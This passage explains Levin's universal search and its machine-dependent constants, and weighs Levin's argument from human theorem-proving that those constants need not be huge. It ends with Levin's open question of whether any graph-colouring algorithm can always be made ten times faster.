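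Changing to another universal machine also multiplies the search time by a constant, because programs then need an interpreter, as described in the first section. If the interpreter has c bits and makes programs r times slower, the bound for each program grows by at most a factor of 2^c · r. The constant for a problem therefore depends on the machine. For any solution, one can design a machine on which a one-bit program prints it, so a small constant is impressive only if someone chose the machine without knowing the solution.

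In *How do we succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, the slides of a talk, Levin (2021) argues that nobody has shown that constants of this kind have to be enormous. He thinks people are tempted to assume that they "must be huge, huge, huge!" because the theorem ignores constants completely. The usual view is that such constants make the theorem useless in practice.

Levin's evidence is that people can prove theorems with brains that did not evolve for it. Insects also solve hard problems efficiently, but evolution had many generations to prepare them for those problems. He concludes that the brain must contain an efficient and fairly universal guessing method. He also notes that people largely agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome. This might mean that their brains share an encoding that wastes few bits.

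A rough calculation shows how much this argument requires. Someone who tests one idea per second for 50 years tests about 1.6 billion ideas, or 2^31. Ten thousand such people test about 2^44. If they searched blindly in order of probability, they could expect to find only solutions within about 44 bits of what they already knew. Either each step in the proofs of famous theorems was within about 44 bits of what mathematicians already knew, or mathematicians do something better than blind search.

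Both are plausible, and neither requires a small constant for a search that starts from nothing. Mathematicians learn from earlier proofs, divide problems into lemmas that they can check separately, and notice when an attempt partly succeeds. Levin admits that such achievements are the work of many people who have read a great many papers. Human success shows that some efficient way of searching exists, given human knowledge, but not how close it is to the best possible one.

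Universal search may also be useful even if its constants are large, as a model for more specialised methods such as the tree searches in the previous section. Li (2026), in *From Levin's Universal Search to Policy-Guided Tree Search*, follows this line of research and says that Levin's search has important applications in AI.

### Levin's tenfold question

Levin's open question about colouring graphs, introduced in the first section, makes the dispute precise. Can every algorithm be made ten times faster on some infinite set of graphs, or is there a "perfect" one that cannot? Any other reasonable constant would do in place of ten. The set has to be infinite because a program can store the answers for finitely many graphs.

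Levin's theorem does not settle this. A perfect algorithm would need the same constant for every competitor, but the theorem's constant, about 4 · 2^L, grows with the competitor's length L, and competitors can be arbitrarily long.

Dividing the time among programs cannot achieve this. At most ten programs can each have a tenth of the time, but infinitely many might each be the fastest on some infinite set of graphs. A perfect algorithm would have to determine, in almost no time, which method suits a given graph. Proving that no perfect algorithm exists would require showing that, for every algorithm, another colours some infinite set of graphs ten times as fast.
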